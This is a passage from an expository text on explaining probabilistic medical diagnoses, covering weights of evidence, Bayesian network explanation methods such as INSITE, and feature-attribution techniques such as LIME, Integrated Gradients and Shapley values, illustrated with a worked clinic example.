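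The team first tried logical rules, MYCIN's certainty factors and a third scheme for combining uncertain evidence, then switched to probabilities and assumed that findings were independent given the disease. According to Henrion and colleagues, an expert who did not know which version was running noticed the improvement immediately. Pathfinder later became a commercial product, IntelliPath, with over 250 systems sold by 1991. Pathfinder's final version no longer needed the independence assumption everywhere. It calculated each weight given the findings already entered, which changes the weight only when findings overlap.

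### Logistic regression and points

Pathfinder needed more than 75,000 probabilities from experts' judgment. When records of past patients are available, developers can estimate the weights from data. The usual method is logistic regression, which fits an equation of this form:

log-odds of disease = constant + (coefficient 1 × finding 1) + (coefficient 2 × finding 2) + ...

Each finding is usually coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, so solving the equation again means adding a column of numbers. Software normally reports the coefficients in natural logarithms, and multiplying them by 4.34 converts them to decibans.

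With enough records from the example clinic, the regression would give a constant of −22.1 and coefficients of +19.1 for a positive test, +12.0 for the symptom and −7.8 for young age. The total is still 1.2 decibans. The entries are larger because the constant now describes an older patient with a negative test and no symptom, and each coefficient compares having a finding with *not* having it. The symptom's 12.0 is the gap between +6.0 when it is present and −6.0 when it is absent.

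Both sheets rank the three findings in the same order, but the rankings can differ. Imagine a fever that occurs in 99% of the sick and 50% of the others. Its presence is weak evidence for the disease (+3.0), while its absence almost rules the disease out (−17.0). The fever's regression coefficient would be 20.0, larger than the test's 19.1. A program that ranked findings by coefficient would therefore report the fever as the main reason for the diagnosis, even though the fever only doubled the odds and the positive test multiplied them by nine.

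Many clinical scores simplify the weights further so that staff can add them by hand. In *Taking a calculated risk*, Spiegelhalter, Crean and colleagues (1987) derived one such score, which estimates the chance of an ulcer from 14 simple questions. Credit scorecards have the same structure.

A method named after Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones combines weights of evidence with regression. *Comparison of predictive models for hepatitis C co-infection among HIV patients* (2020) sets out the steps, using patients in Cambodia. The researchers first calculated each finding's Bayes factor separately and kept the findings that at least doubled or halved the odds. They then entered the logarithms of these factors into a logistic regression, which gave each one a multiplier. The multiplier is close to 1 when findings are independent, which barely changes the weights, and is generally smaller when findings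 overlap. A multiplier of 0.5 would cut the example symptom from +6.0 to +3.0 decibans. Finally, the researchers dropped findings whose adjusted weight was too small and rounded the rest to whole numbers of points. *Development of a clinical prediction score for Ebola virus disease screening* (2024) applied the same method to triage in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

This rounding loses precision. One point on this scale equals 4.3 decibans, whereas Good persuaded the codebreakers to round to half a deciban. The example patient would score 2 points for the test, 1 for the symptom and −1 for young age. The symptom and age now tie in size, and the total of 2 points corresponds to a probability of about 45%, whereas the unrounded weights put it above 50%. If the system bases its advice on the points, a faithful explanation must rank the findings by points, including ties, even though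 the unrounded weights may be medically better.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the clinic's form asks about the example symptom in two ways, as "breathless on the stairs" and "out of breath when climbing". Any patient who ticks one ticks the other. 80% of sick patients and 20% of the others tick each answer, so a balance sheet that treats the answers as independent adds 6.0 decibans twice, and the second addition raises the posterior from 57.1% to 84.2%. The second answer contains no new information, so the correct probability is still 57.1%. Running the same test twice can cause the same error.

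One remedy is to remove overlapping findings before adding up the rest. *Experiments Using Belief Functions and Weights of Evidence* describes a procedure that uses statistical tests to check which findings are independent. It takes the strongest finding, discards every other finding that is not independent of it, and repeats this with those left. This would fix the breathlessness question. But when findings overlap only in part, the procedure discards real evidence, and a user may wonder why a finding they entered has no line on the sheet. Developers who use such tests should run them separately among patients with the disease and patients without it, since findings that share a cause will be associated across all the clinic's patients.

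Double counting can also occur when no two findings measure the same thing. Good notes that the independence condition usually requires each side of the comparison to be a simple hypothesis, and "everyone without the disease" is often a mixture of groups. In the example clinic the mixture caused no error, because the second disease affected only the symptom. Suppose instead that the second disease also made the test positive in half its patients, and that the test was positive in only 5% of people with neither disease. The rate of positive tests among everyone without the first disease would still be 10%, so the balance sheet would be the same and still give 57.1%. But most people without the first disease who had both the symptom and a positive test would have the second disease, and the correct probability would be 34.8%. Comparing the two diseases directly avoids this problem, as long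 as the findings are independent within each disease.

Systems that relied on the independence assumption, which critics nicknamed "idiot's Bayes", sometimes did very well. Henrion and colleagues cite a program by de Dombal's group for acute abdominal pain that averaged over 90% correct diagnoses, compared with 65% to 80% for expert physicians. This is good evidence that the program chose the right disease but weaker evidence for the individual weights, because a program can count some findings twice and still rank the right disease first.

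The independence assumption worked less well for newborn babies with heart defects, where Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993) report disappointing first results in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*. In the belief network they built instead, the oxygen readings from the upper and lower body both depend on how short of oxygen the baby remains while breathing extra oxygen. A balance sheet would give each reading its full weight, although the second partly repeats the first.

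## Ranking findings that depend on one another

When the clinic's form asked about breathlessness twice, the balance sheet counted one symptom as two. A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, avoids this error and gives the right probability, but it does not come with a list of weights. To rank the findings, a program has to test the network, usually by removing a finding and recalculating the probability.

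### How a Bayesian network combines findings

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a variable, such as a disease or a test result, and an arrow runs from a "parent" node to a "child" node whose probabilities depend on it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

Šutovský illustrates this with part of a network about comas. Metastatic cancer can raise the calcium in a patient's blood and can also produce a brain tumor. Either can cause a coma, and the tumor can also cause severe headaches. Five yes-or-no variables have 32 possible combinations, so a complete table would need 31 probabilities (the last follows from the rest). The network needs only 11: one for the cancer, two each for calcium, tumor and headache, and four for the coma, which has two direct causes.

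Suppose the laboratory runs a second test on the example patient's sample, and this test always agrees with the first. In the network, the disease has arrows to the symptom, the patient's age group and the state of the sample, and the sample's state has an arrow to each test. (Arrows mark statistical dependence, which need not be causal.) The first positive result establishes the state of the sample, so the second adds no information, and the network still gives the correct posterior of 57.1%. A balance sheet that counted both tests would multiply the odds by nine twice and give 92.3%.

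### The cost of omitting a finding

INSITE, the explanation program that Suermondt described in his 1992 thesis, begins by measuring how much the probability of the conclusion changes when it treats one finding as unknown and keeps all the others. Suermondt called this change the cost of omission. A more general name is leave-one-out influence.

INSITE can measure the distance between the two probabilities in several ways. Suermondt compared a number of them, including the difference in log-odds, and chose cross-entropy. For each possible value of the conclusion, the program divides its probability given all the findings by its probability with one finding removed, takes the logarithm, and weights it by the first probability. The cost is the sum. Removing the example patient's symptom lowers the probability of disease from 57.1% to 25%, which costs

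0.571 × log₂(0.571 / 0.25) + 0.429 × log₂(0.429 / 0.75) = 0.34 bits

Removing young age raises the probability to 80%, a change of 0.19 bits. *A Progressive Explanation of Inference in 'Hybrid' Bayesian Networks* (Kyrimi and Marsh, 2016) points out that a move from 90% to 91% is larger on this measure than one from 50% to 51%, which suits medicine because probabilities near 0 or 100% represent near certainty.

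Few users could say how many bits matter to them, so the user instead gives INSITE a range within which a change in the posterior would make no difference, and the program converts the edge of that range into a threshold in bits. If the physician does not care about a change of five percentage points, a move from 57.1% to 52.1% sets the threshold at about 0.007 bits. Kyrimi and Marsh object that the right range may change with every question, and that a clinician under time pressure will struggle to choose one.

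### When removing findings one at a time fails

Suermondt called removing each finding separately a one-way analysis. For the example patient, it gives a badly misleading answer. The symptom and young age both pass the threshold, but removing the first test leaves the probability at 57.1%, because the second test still indicates the state of the sample. Removing only the second test changes nothing either. The program would therefore list the symptom as the only evidence for the disease and omit the tests, even though removing both tests together lowers the probability to 12.9%.

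These calculations are correct, because each test is redundant while the other is present. But a finding can contribute to a diagnosis even if removing it changes nothing.

INSITE checks for this with a sufficiency test. It keeps the findings that the one-way analysis selected, removes all the others at once, and compares the resulting posterior with the original. With only the symptom and young age, the example patient's probability is 12.9% instead of 57.1%, so the selection fails the test.

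A developer could also report how much of the change in probability a selection of findings explains. Šutovský describes a measure by Chajewska and Draper that compares the probability given the selection with both the prior and the posterior. All the findings together raise the patient's probability by 47.1 percentage points, from 10% to 57.1%. The symptom and young age alone raise it by 2.9 points, about 6% of the change. A physician can understand this percentage more easily than a value in bits.

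The sufficiency test shows that something important is missing but not what it is. To find out for certain, INSITE would have to try removing every possible combination of findings, which Suermondt called a multi-way analysis. Each finding can be kept or removed, so *n* findings have 2ⁿ combinations. The example patient's four findings have 16. The anesthesia cases that Suermondt and Cooper used in their trial had nine monitor readings each, which makes 512. Twenty findings have more than a million combinations and thirty more than a billion, and the program must recalculate the network for each one. INSITE therefore estimates how long the full search would take and uses the one-way analysis instead if the wait would be too long.

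Removing findings in pairs takes less computation, since twenty findings form only 190 pairs. This would catch the repeated test but miss a test repeated three times. A developer who knows that several results come from one sample can do better by removing them as a group. In the example, the tests then rank first, since removing them lowers the estimate from 57.1% to 12.9%, followed by the symptom (down to 25%) and young age (up to 80%).

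### Sufficient and crucial findings

When the full search is feasible, INSITE reports sufficient sets of findings and crucial findings. A set is *sufficient* if its findings alone give a posterior within the threshold of the one given by all the evidence. Removing some sufficient sets would also change the posterior by more than the threshold, and a finding is *crucial* if it belongs to every one of those sets.

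For the example patient with a five-point range, a sufficient set must contain the symptom, young age and at least one test. The symptom and young age are crucial because they are in every sufficient set. Neither test is crucial, because the other can replace it. A screen that highlighted only the crucial findings would again leave out the tests, which are the strongest evidence, even after a complete search. INSITE also listed the sufficient sets, which the physician would need to see in this case.

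The result also depends on the threshold. Suppose the physician widens the range from five points to ten. One positive test by itself gives a probability of 50%, which now counts as close enough to 57.1%. Only two sets are then sufficient and also change the posterior substantially when removed: the two tests together, and all four findings. Both tests become crucial, and the symptom and young age no longer are, even though the patient and the network are the same. Developers should test whether small changes to the threshold alter their explanations before using it to highlight findings.

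### Adding findings to the prior instead

The opposite approach is to start with no findings and see how far each one moves the prior by itself. BANTER, a tutoring program for medical students that Haddawy and colleagues based on INSITE, worked in this direction. The two approaches give very different pictures of the example patient:

| Finding | Removed from the full set | Added alone to the prior |
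|---|---|---|
| First test | 57.1% → 57.1% | 10% → 50% |
| Second test | 57.1% → 57.1% | 10% → 50% |
| Symptom | 57.1% → 25% | 10% → 30.8% |
| Young age | 57.1% → 80% | 10% → 3.6% |
| Both tests | 57.1% → 12.9% | 10% → 50% |

Adding each finding on its own ranks the tests highest, as a physician would expect. But it lists two strong results without showing that they overlap, so a reader who combines them will count the shared evidence twice, as the balance sheet does. The four separate additions total 94 points, twice the actual rise of 47, while the four separate removals total only 9. Neither column divides the conclusion among the findings. One attraction of Shapley values is that they do, by averaging each finding's effect over every order in which the findings can be added.

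Adding each finding on its own can also miss evidence that matters only in combination. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 1990) gives the example of Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be catching a cold or reacting to a cat. He then notices small paw prints on the furniture, which make a cat more likely and a cold less likely. Then he hears a small dog barking next door. The dog could have left the paw prints, so the cat becomes less likely again and the cold more likely.

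With Henrion and Druzdzel's probabilities, the chance that Harry has a cold starts at 8%, rises to 52% with the sneeze, drops to 27% with the paw prints and rises again to 45% with the barking. The barking alone would have left it at 8%, because barking affects the chance of a cold only when there are paw prints and a sneeze to explain. The barking therefore has no influence when measured by adding it alone to the prior, but an influence of 18 points when measured by removing it from the full set of findings.

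Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) compare the two approaches in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* and reach a similar conclusion. Adding a finding alone ignores the rest of the case. Removing a finding can fail to show its influence when two causes are present and either is enough to produce the effect, which is another form of the repeated-test problem. They suggest that a combination would sometimes be better, but chose removal for their system because it takes account of the other evidence. For a developer who can run both, a large difference between the columns is a sign that findings overlap or interact.

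### Detecting findings that conflict

Cross-entropy is never negative, so it measures how much a finding matters but not whether it counts for or against the conclusion. INSITE determines that separately by checking whether the finding moved the probability in the same direction as all the findings together. The example patient's findings together raised the probability of disease. The symptom also raised it, from 25% to 57.1%, so it supports the result. Young age lowered it from 80% to 57.1%, so it conflicts with the result.

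When two tests are redundant, neither changes the probability on its own. Under the rule as Šutovský states it, "no change" is a different direction from "up", so both tests would conflict with the diagnosis they support. A program should check direction only for findings, or groups of findings, that have passed the threshold.

INSITE also checks whether one finding has a larger effect than all the evidence together. Suppose a different young patient at the clinic has one positive test but does not have the symptom. The probability of disease is 7.7%, slightly below the prior of 10%. Without the finding about the symptom, it would be 25%. Removing this one finding changes the probability far more than removing all three, because the positive test had almost cancelled the other two. Such a finding "dominates" the rest, and the user should see it because the small overall change hides a strong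 conflict among the findings.

These rules work well when the conclusion is yes or no. With three possible diagnoses, a finding may shift the probability of one in the same direction as the overall evidence and that of another in the opposite direction. Kyrimi and colleagues call such effects mixed and classify them by the larger part. Letting the user choose two diagnoses to compare directly, as NESTOR did, would often be clearer.

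### Finding the chains of reasoning

After INSITE selects the findings, it looks for the routes by which they influenced the conclusion. In the coma network, suppose a patient is in a coma and has a severe headache, and the physician asks why cancer has become more probable. One route runs from the headache through the brain tumor to cancer. Two routes run from the coma, one through the tumor and one through the calcium. The headache also has a less obvious route. It suggests a tumor, and because a tumor would account for the coma, high calcium is less necessary as an explanation, which slightly weakens the case for cancer.

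A large network may contain far too many routes to show, so INSITE discards them in stages, with the cheapest checks first:

1. It uses the arrows alone to drop every node that cannot affect the answer, given what the user has already entered.
2. It lists the routes from each important finding to the conclusion. If all of a finding's routes pass through one node, it analyses the stretch they share only once.
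3. It drops a route if the probabilities of some node along it have hardly changed, since little evidence can have passed through. It makes an exception for nodes like the coma, where two causes meet, because these can carry evidence from one cause to the other even if their own probabilities stay the same.
4. It deletes the remaining arrows one at a time. If this changes the posterior substantially but leaves the prior much as it was, the arrow carries evidence and stays in the explanation. If the prior changes too, the result is hard to interpret.

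Finally, INSITE applies the conflict check to the arrows to show the user which routes support the conclusion and which oppose it. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network, but Šutovský reports that INSITE ran in a reasonable time on ALARM, the 37-node anesthesia network in Suermondt and Cooper's trial.

In *Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks*, Madigan, Mosurski and Almond (1997) drew evidence as a flow along channels between the nodes. According to Šutovský, the width of a channel shows how much weight of evidence could pass if the user knew the state of the intermediate node for certain, and a band inside it shows how much actually passes, with blue for evidence in favor and red for evidence against.

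Suppose the example clinic's laboratory misread one sample in ten. Knowing the sample's true state would still provide 95 centibans (hundredths of a ban) of evidence for the disease, but a positive result would provide only 66. The user would see a band filling about two thirds of its channel and could tell that a more careful test would help.

The display requires a single route between each finding and the conclusion, so the program must first convert other networks to that form. The display's weights also depend on the order in which the user enters the findings, because the program calculates each weight given the findings already entered. With the repeated test, the first result entered gets 95 centibans and the second gets zero. The total correctly counts the evidence once, but if a physician entered the results in the opposite order, the other result would get the 95 centibans.

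### A faster method for emergency medicine

INSITE requires the user to set a threshold, and its search may take a long time. Neither suits an emergency department. Kyrimi and colleagues simplified it for a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, within the first ten minutes of hospital care. Their program removes findings only one at a time and sets the threshold automatically. It starts with a strict threshold, based on a fixed share of the total change from prior to posterior, and relaxes it until at least half of the findings pass. It also replaces cross-entropy with the Hellinger distance, which always lies between 0 and 1 and works for continuous quantities such as blood pressure.

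In one example, six findings together raise a probability from 9.7% to 20%. Removing each finding on its own changes the 20% to 19%, 15%, 27%, 11%, 21% and 26%, respectively. The program keeps the fourth, third and sixth findings, whose removal changes the probability by nine, seven and six points. The second finding, whose removal changes it by five points, just misses the threshold. Users who see only the selected findings cannot tell how close it came.

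The explanation has three levels. The first lists the selected findings for and against the prediction. The second gives the unobserved conditions that link those findings to the prediction, and the third shows how each finding affected those conditions. To save time, the program looks for linking conditions only among the target's immediate neighbours: its parents, its children and its children's other parents.

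For one injured patient, the program predicted an 11% chance of coagulopathy, a relative increase of 14% over the average trauma patient. Fluids given before hospital, a very low consciousness score, blood in the chest and a high-energy injury supported the increase, while high blood pressure, low lactate and the absence of a long-bone fracture did not. The second level helped explain the conflict, since the patient very probably had a good oxygen supply to the tissues but was more than three times as likely as average to have severe tissue injury.

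The program labelled the first three supporting findings "Very important", which means that each one dominates in INSITE's sense. All the evidence together had moved the probability by little more than one percentage point. When strong findings nearly cancel each other out, several of them can easily outweigh a total that small. A clinician could misread the label as meaning a high risk of coagulopathy.

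Like one-way analysis, the method can also miss interactions between findings. For the example patient with the repeated test, it would select the symptom and young age, half of the four findings, and then stop. Kyrimi and colleagues accept this risk in return for speed. A single sufficiency test would add only one calculation and would at least let the system warn the user.

Sixteen clinicians evaluated the explanations on ten cases that the network had predicted correctly. In 71% of their responses, the explanation included at least half of the factors that the clinician had called significant. This measure is lenient because extra factors did not lower the score, so an explanation that listed every finding would have scored 100%. Agreement with clinicians also does not establish that the listed factors drove the network's prediction.

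The explanations did not measurably increase trust (p = 0.82), and the clinicians chose the same actions as before. For patients who did have coagulopathy, clinicians who saw an explanation rated the risk higher than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.048). Risk assessments for the other patients did not improve. One barely significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence of a benefit. Kyrimi and colleagues suggest that the explanations changed little because the clinicians were experienced and the cases were close to what they expected. The clinicians liked the short first level of the explanation but found the third too wordy.

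### Describing the network's reasoning in words

More recent work focuses on the routes from the evidence to the conclusion. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, treat each route as an argument, calculate its strength, and describe the strongest arguments in sentences. Their main advance is a test for whether two arguments belong together.

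The test compares the two arguments' combined effect on the odds with the product of their separate effects. Suppose a light comes on only if two switches are both on, and each switch is on half the time. The light has a 25% chance of being on. Learning that one switch is on raises this to 50%, which triples the odds. If the arguments were independent, learning that both switches are on would triple the odds twice and give 75%. But the light is certain to be on when both switches are, so the program presents the two arguments as one.

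This would also detect the repeated test. Each positive result alone multiplies the odds of disease by nine. Multiplying the two factors would give 81, but because the results share a sample node, their combined factor is still nine. The program would describe the two results together, whereas a one-way analysis would omit both.

The program writes the explanation by filling in templates. For a patient with an abnormal chest X-ray and no tuberculosis, the text states that the X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" much more likely, and that this, together with the absence of tuberculosis, makes lung cancer much more likely. The program can also phrase the last step as a contrast between what the X-ray would usually suggest and what it suggests once the physician has ruled out tuberculosis.

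The word "strongly" covers any change in log-odds between 1 and 10. With natural logarithms, that means the odds change by a factor of between about 2.7 and 22,000. The example patient's test, symptom and age would all count as strong, although their factors are nine, four and three. The program lists arguments in order of strength, but readers cannot tell from the wording whether the first is slightly or vastly stronger than the second.

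The arguments only approximate the network's own calculation. On seven networks with up to 37 nodes, the probabilities they implied differed from those of a standard method by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The two sets rose and fell together closely (rank correlations of at least 0.92), so the arguments probably identify the right routes more reliably than they measure the strength of those routes. They tended to overstate the strength of the evidence. The search also slows quickly as networks grow, and Sevilla and colleagues recommend it for networks of around 20 nodes.

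The researchers compared their text with Kyrimi's method and with a plain statement of how the probability had changed, using an eight-node network about lung disease. After exclusions, 21 participants remained, most with a background in computing or engineering. Asked which explanation best helped them understand the reasoning, they gave 27 of 41 votes to the new method, nine to the plain statement and five to Kyrimi's. Some did not see why Kyrimi's method had left out certain findings. When asked about combining methods, just over half wanted the new text together with the plain statement. The participants came from the researchers' professional network but did not know which method was the researchers' own. They rated their own understanding and were not tested on it.

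In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) then showed the same kind of explanation to 124 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about Bayesian networks. In one scenario, a car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and its driver had medical costs of about $10,000. These facts raised the network's probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants rated the prediction first without an explanation and then with one that described two routes in words and diagrams.

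Most of the 88 people in the final analysis agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust. But everyone saw the version without an explanation first, and there was no comparison group, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing the same case twice. The researchers also excluded 25 people who scored below four out of five on a quiz about the networks, so the ratings come from people who already understood the basics.

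The participants' written comments are more useful to a developer than their ratings. Some participants asked why the medical costs appeared in one route and not in another. Others noticed that the text described a change as weak while the diagram beside it showed a large one, because the text covered a single step and the diagram showed the effect of all the evidence. Before they saw the explanation, many had wanted to know how much each fact contributed, and some still asked for numbers at each step afterwards. A short ranking of the facts, with the probability before and after removing each one, would show how much each contributed, provided the program removes overlapping facts together.

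## Ranking the inputs of a learned model

Many learned models contain nothing as readable as a belief network's probability tables, which a physician can check one at a time. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a system that predicts whether a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low in the next five minutes. Its model consists of 1,242 decision trees. Each tree is a series of up to six yes-or-no questions about the patient, ending in a small amount to add to or subtract from the log-odds of this happening.

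Each of these trees is about as readable as a MYCIN rule. But a full trace of one prediction could list 7,452 answers, and the same input might raise the risk in some trees and lower it in others. In a neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums, the meaning of each weight depends on all the others.

Developers usually measure the influence of inputs by changing them and recording what happens to the output. They have to decide which inputs to change together and what values to replace them with.

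### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is the leave-one-out influence that INSITE used. A belief network can treat a finding as unknown, but most learned models need a value for every input, so the developer has to choose a replacement value for the input left out.

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to QCancer, a regression tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. One of their invented patients is a 65-year-old woman who smokes heavily, has indigestion and difficulty swallowing, and has lost her appetite. QCancer estimates her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. The baseline is a healthy 40-year-old woman who does not smoke. Replacing the patient's values with the baseline's, one at a time, lowers the risk by 30.8 percentage points for difficulty swallowing,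 28.7 for age, 22.1 for indigestion, 17.7 for smoking and 11.3 for loss of appetite. Replacing her body mass index raises the risk by 2.2 points.

These effects add up to about 108 points, although the risk is only 31.9%. The findings reinforce one another, so removing one also removes part of what the others contribute, and the method counts that shared part several times. In contrast, the method undercounted the effect of the example patient's repeated test, where the separate removals accounted for only 9 of the 47 points.

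### Fitting a simple local model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, changes several inputs at once. Lundberg and Lee (2017) describe how it works in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The program makes many altered copies of the case, each with some inputs switched off, and runs the model on all of them. Switching an input off means deleting a word from a text or replacing a patch of a picture with the average of the surrounding pixels. The program then fits a linear equation to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original case and penalizing complex equations. The coefficients of the equation are the influences of the inputs.

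Suppose a program fits a linear equation to the probability of disease for all 16 combinations of the example patient's findings, weighting each combination equally. The equation assigns +27.1 points to the symptom, +19.4 to each test and −21.0 to young age. The tests now have an influence because some of the combinations lack both of them. But the equation puts the patient's chance of disease at 65.8%, when the correct figure is 57.1%. LIME gives more weight to the copies closest to the patient, which should narrow this gap. However, Lundberg and Lee show that LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb and that its influences need not add up to the prediction.

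LIME also uses a random sample of copies, so two runs on the same case can produce different explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) considers this a serious drawback for high-stakes clinical decisions, where others must be able to reproduce the explanation.

### Heat maps for images

A medical scan may contain a million pixels, so switching them off in different combinations is slow. Most image models are neural networks, for which a program can directly calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, and coloring each pixel by its gradient produces a heat map, also called a saliency map.

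The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains how this can hide an important input. Suppose a model's score for a tumor rises by 10 points for each unit of a spot's brightness, up to a brightness of 5, and then stays at 50. If the spot in a scan has a brightness of 8, making it slightly brighter doesn't change the score, so its gradient is zero. The heat map leaves the spot blank, although it produced the entire score.

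Integrated Gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, corrects this by following the image all the way from a baseline, such as a black picture:

influence of a pixel = (actual brightness − baseline brightness) × average gradient along the way

For the spot, the gradient is 10 over the first five eighths of the way and zero after that, so it averages 6.25. Multiplying this by the change of 8 in brightness gives 50, the whole score. The influences of all the pixels always add up to the difference between the scan's score and the baseline's. The method takes more computation because the program typically calculates the gradient at 20 to 300 steps.

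The choice of baseline matters here too. If the baseline is black, a black pixel in the scan gets no credit because it matches the baseline, even if the darkness is the sign of disease. A collapsed lung, for example, shows up as a dark area on a chest X-ray.

Grad-CAM works with regions of the image. Filters partway through an image network each produce a coarse map of where they detect a pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by the gradient of the score with respect to it, adds the maps together and lays the result over the picture as a heat map. Wang and colleagues describe its use with models that predict, from a photograph of a patient's face, whether inserting a breathing tube will be difficult. If the heat map covers the jaw and neck, the model may be using relevant anatomy, but if it covers the background, the model has learned something unrelated to the airway. They warn that a map over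 the right anatomy can still misrepresent the network's calculation. The map also shows only location, so a physician cannot tell from it whether the shape of the jaw or the shadow under it raised the score.

### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way of dividing credit in games where players earn something together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the employees arrive one at a time, an employee's Shapley value is the amount by which the profit rises when they arrive, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

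For a model, the inputs take the place of the employees and the output takes the place of the profit. If there are *n* inputs, and v(S) is the output when the program knows only the inputs in the set S, the Shapley value of input *i* is

sum over all sets S without *i* of: [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and *i*) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and an exclamation mark after a number means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. The second is the change in the output when *i* is added to S.

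Shapley proved that this is the only division of credit that always meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total change in the output.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference to every combination of the others get the same share.
- Null player: an input that makes no difference to any combination gets zero.
- Linearity: if the output is the sum of two others, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

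Sarpong and Commey set out the proof, which starts with a game that has value 1 if every member of a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group make no difference, so they get zero. The members are interchangeable, so they divide the 1 equally. Any other game is a sum of such games, each multiplied by some number, so linearity fixes everyone's share.

Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from slightly different conditions. The most useful condition for a developer is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, that input's share must not fall.

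### Shapley values for the example patient

The example patient's findings can be checked by hand, because the two tests always agree and only eight different probabilities occur:

| What the program knows | Probability of disease |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| One or both tests | 50% |
| Symptom | 30.8% |
| Young age | 3.6% |
| Test(s) and symptom | 80% |
| Test(s) and young age | 25% |
| Symptom and young age | 12.9% |
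| Test(s), symptom and young age | 57.1% |

The symptom comes first in a quarter of the orders, and then raises the probability by 20.8 points. It comes last in another quarter and raises it by 32.1. If it comes second, it follows one of the tests (+30 for either) or young age (+9.3). If it comes third, it follows both tests (+30) or one test and young age (+32.1 for either test). Each of these six cases makes up a twelfth of the orders. The average is

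20.8/4 + (30 + 30 + 9.3)/12 + (30 + 32.1 + 32.1)/12 + 32.1/4 = 26.9 points

A test adds nothing if the other test has already arrived, which happens in half of the orders. In the other half it adds 39.1 points on average, so its Shapley value is 19.6. The same calculation can be done in decibans, or with the two tests treated as a single input:

| Input | Points | Decibans | Points, tests grouped | Decibans, tests grouped |
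|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | +26.9 | +6.0 | +24.2 | +6.0 |
| First test | +19.6 | +4.8 | | |
| Second test | +19.6 | +4.8 | | |
| Both tests | | | +39.9 | +9.5 |
| Young age | −18.9 | −4.8 | −16.9 | −4.8 |

Both columns add up to 47.1 points, apart from rounding, which is the rise from 10% to 57.1%. The program counts the tests as evidence for the disease without double-counting them. This is better than removing each finding from the full set or adding each one to the prior.

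The ranking can still mislead. The symptom comes first only because credit is split among the tests. If the laboratory ran the test ten times, each result would get less than one deciban, and the results would rank last even though together they are the strongest evidence. Grouping the tests puts them first, as it did with leave-one-out influence. In decibans, grouping doesn't change the scores of the other findings, and each score exactly equals the finding's weight of evidence. In points, the scores for the symptom and young age both change slightly.

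### How SHAP estimates the values, and what it costs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is Lundberg and Lee's name for Shapley values for a model's prediction, and for a family of methods for estimating them. Shapley values are defined over every combination of inputs, and for Prescience, which has 3,905 inputs, the number of combinations has 1,176 digits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast for every model as the number of inputs grows.

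One solution is to sample random orders of the inputs. For each order, the program adds the inputs one by one and records how much each one changes the prediction. It then averages each input's changes over all the sampled orders. The estimate is right on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders. Each step also needs an average over replacement values for the inputs not yet added. With 50 inputs, 1,000 orders and 100 past patients to supply those values, explaining one prediction takes about five million runs of the model.

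Kernel SHAP gets more out of each run. Like LIME, it switches inputs off in various combinations and fits a linear equation, but Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A combination of *k* inputs out of *n* gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ (number of combinations of size k) × k × (n − k) ]

For the example patient, combinations of one or three findings get a weight of 1/4 and combinations of two get 1/8. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, so the equation must match the model exactly at 10% and 57.1%, both of which the fit with equal weights missed.

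When a model has many inputs, Kernel SHAP has to sample combinations of them, so its results vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on three datasets. With 10 and 79 inputs, the results settled fastest with a version of Kernel SHAP that follows each sampled combination with one made up of the inputs it left out. With 280 inputs, taking more samples for the inputs whose effects varied most worked better. A developer should run the explanation twice and check that the top of the ranking stays the same.

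Models made of decision trees don't require sampling, because TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact Shapley values. Its running time is proportional to the number of trees, times the number of endpoints per tree, times the square of the depth, or roughly three million steps for a model the size of Prescience's. Deep SHAP similarly uses the structure of neural networks, but its values are approximate. FastSHAP trains a second model to predict the Shapley values, so most of the computation happens before the first user asks for an explanation.

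### Two ways to fill in missing inputs

The Shapley formula requires a value for the model's output when some inputs are missing. Its four conditions hold whatever rule the developer uses to supply that value, so they cannot determine which rule is right. The two common rules can rank the inputs very differently.

Suppose a learned model gives the example patient the correct probability of 57.1% using only the first test result, the symptom and the patient's age. The record also contains the second test result, which the model does not use.

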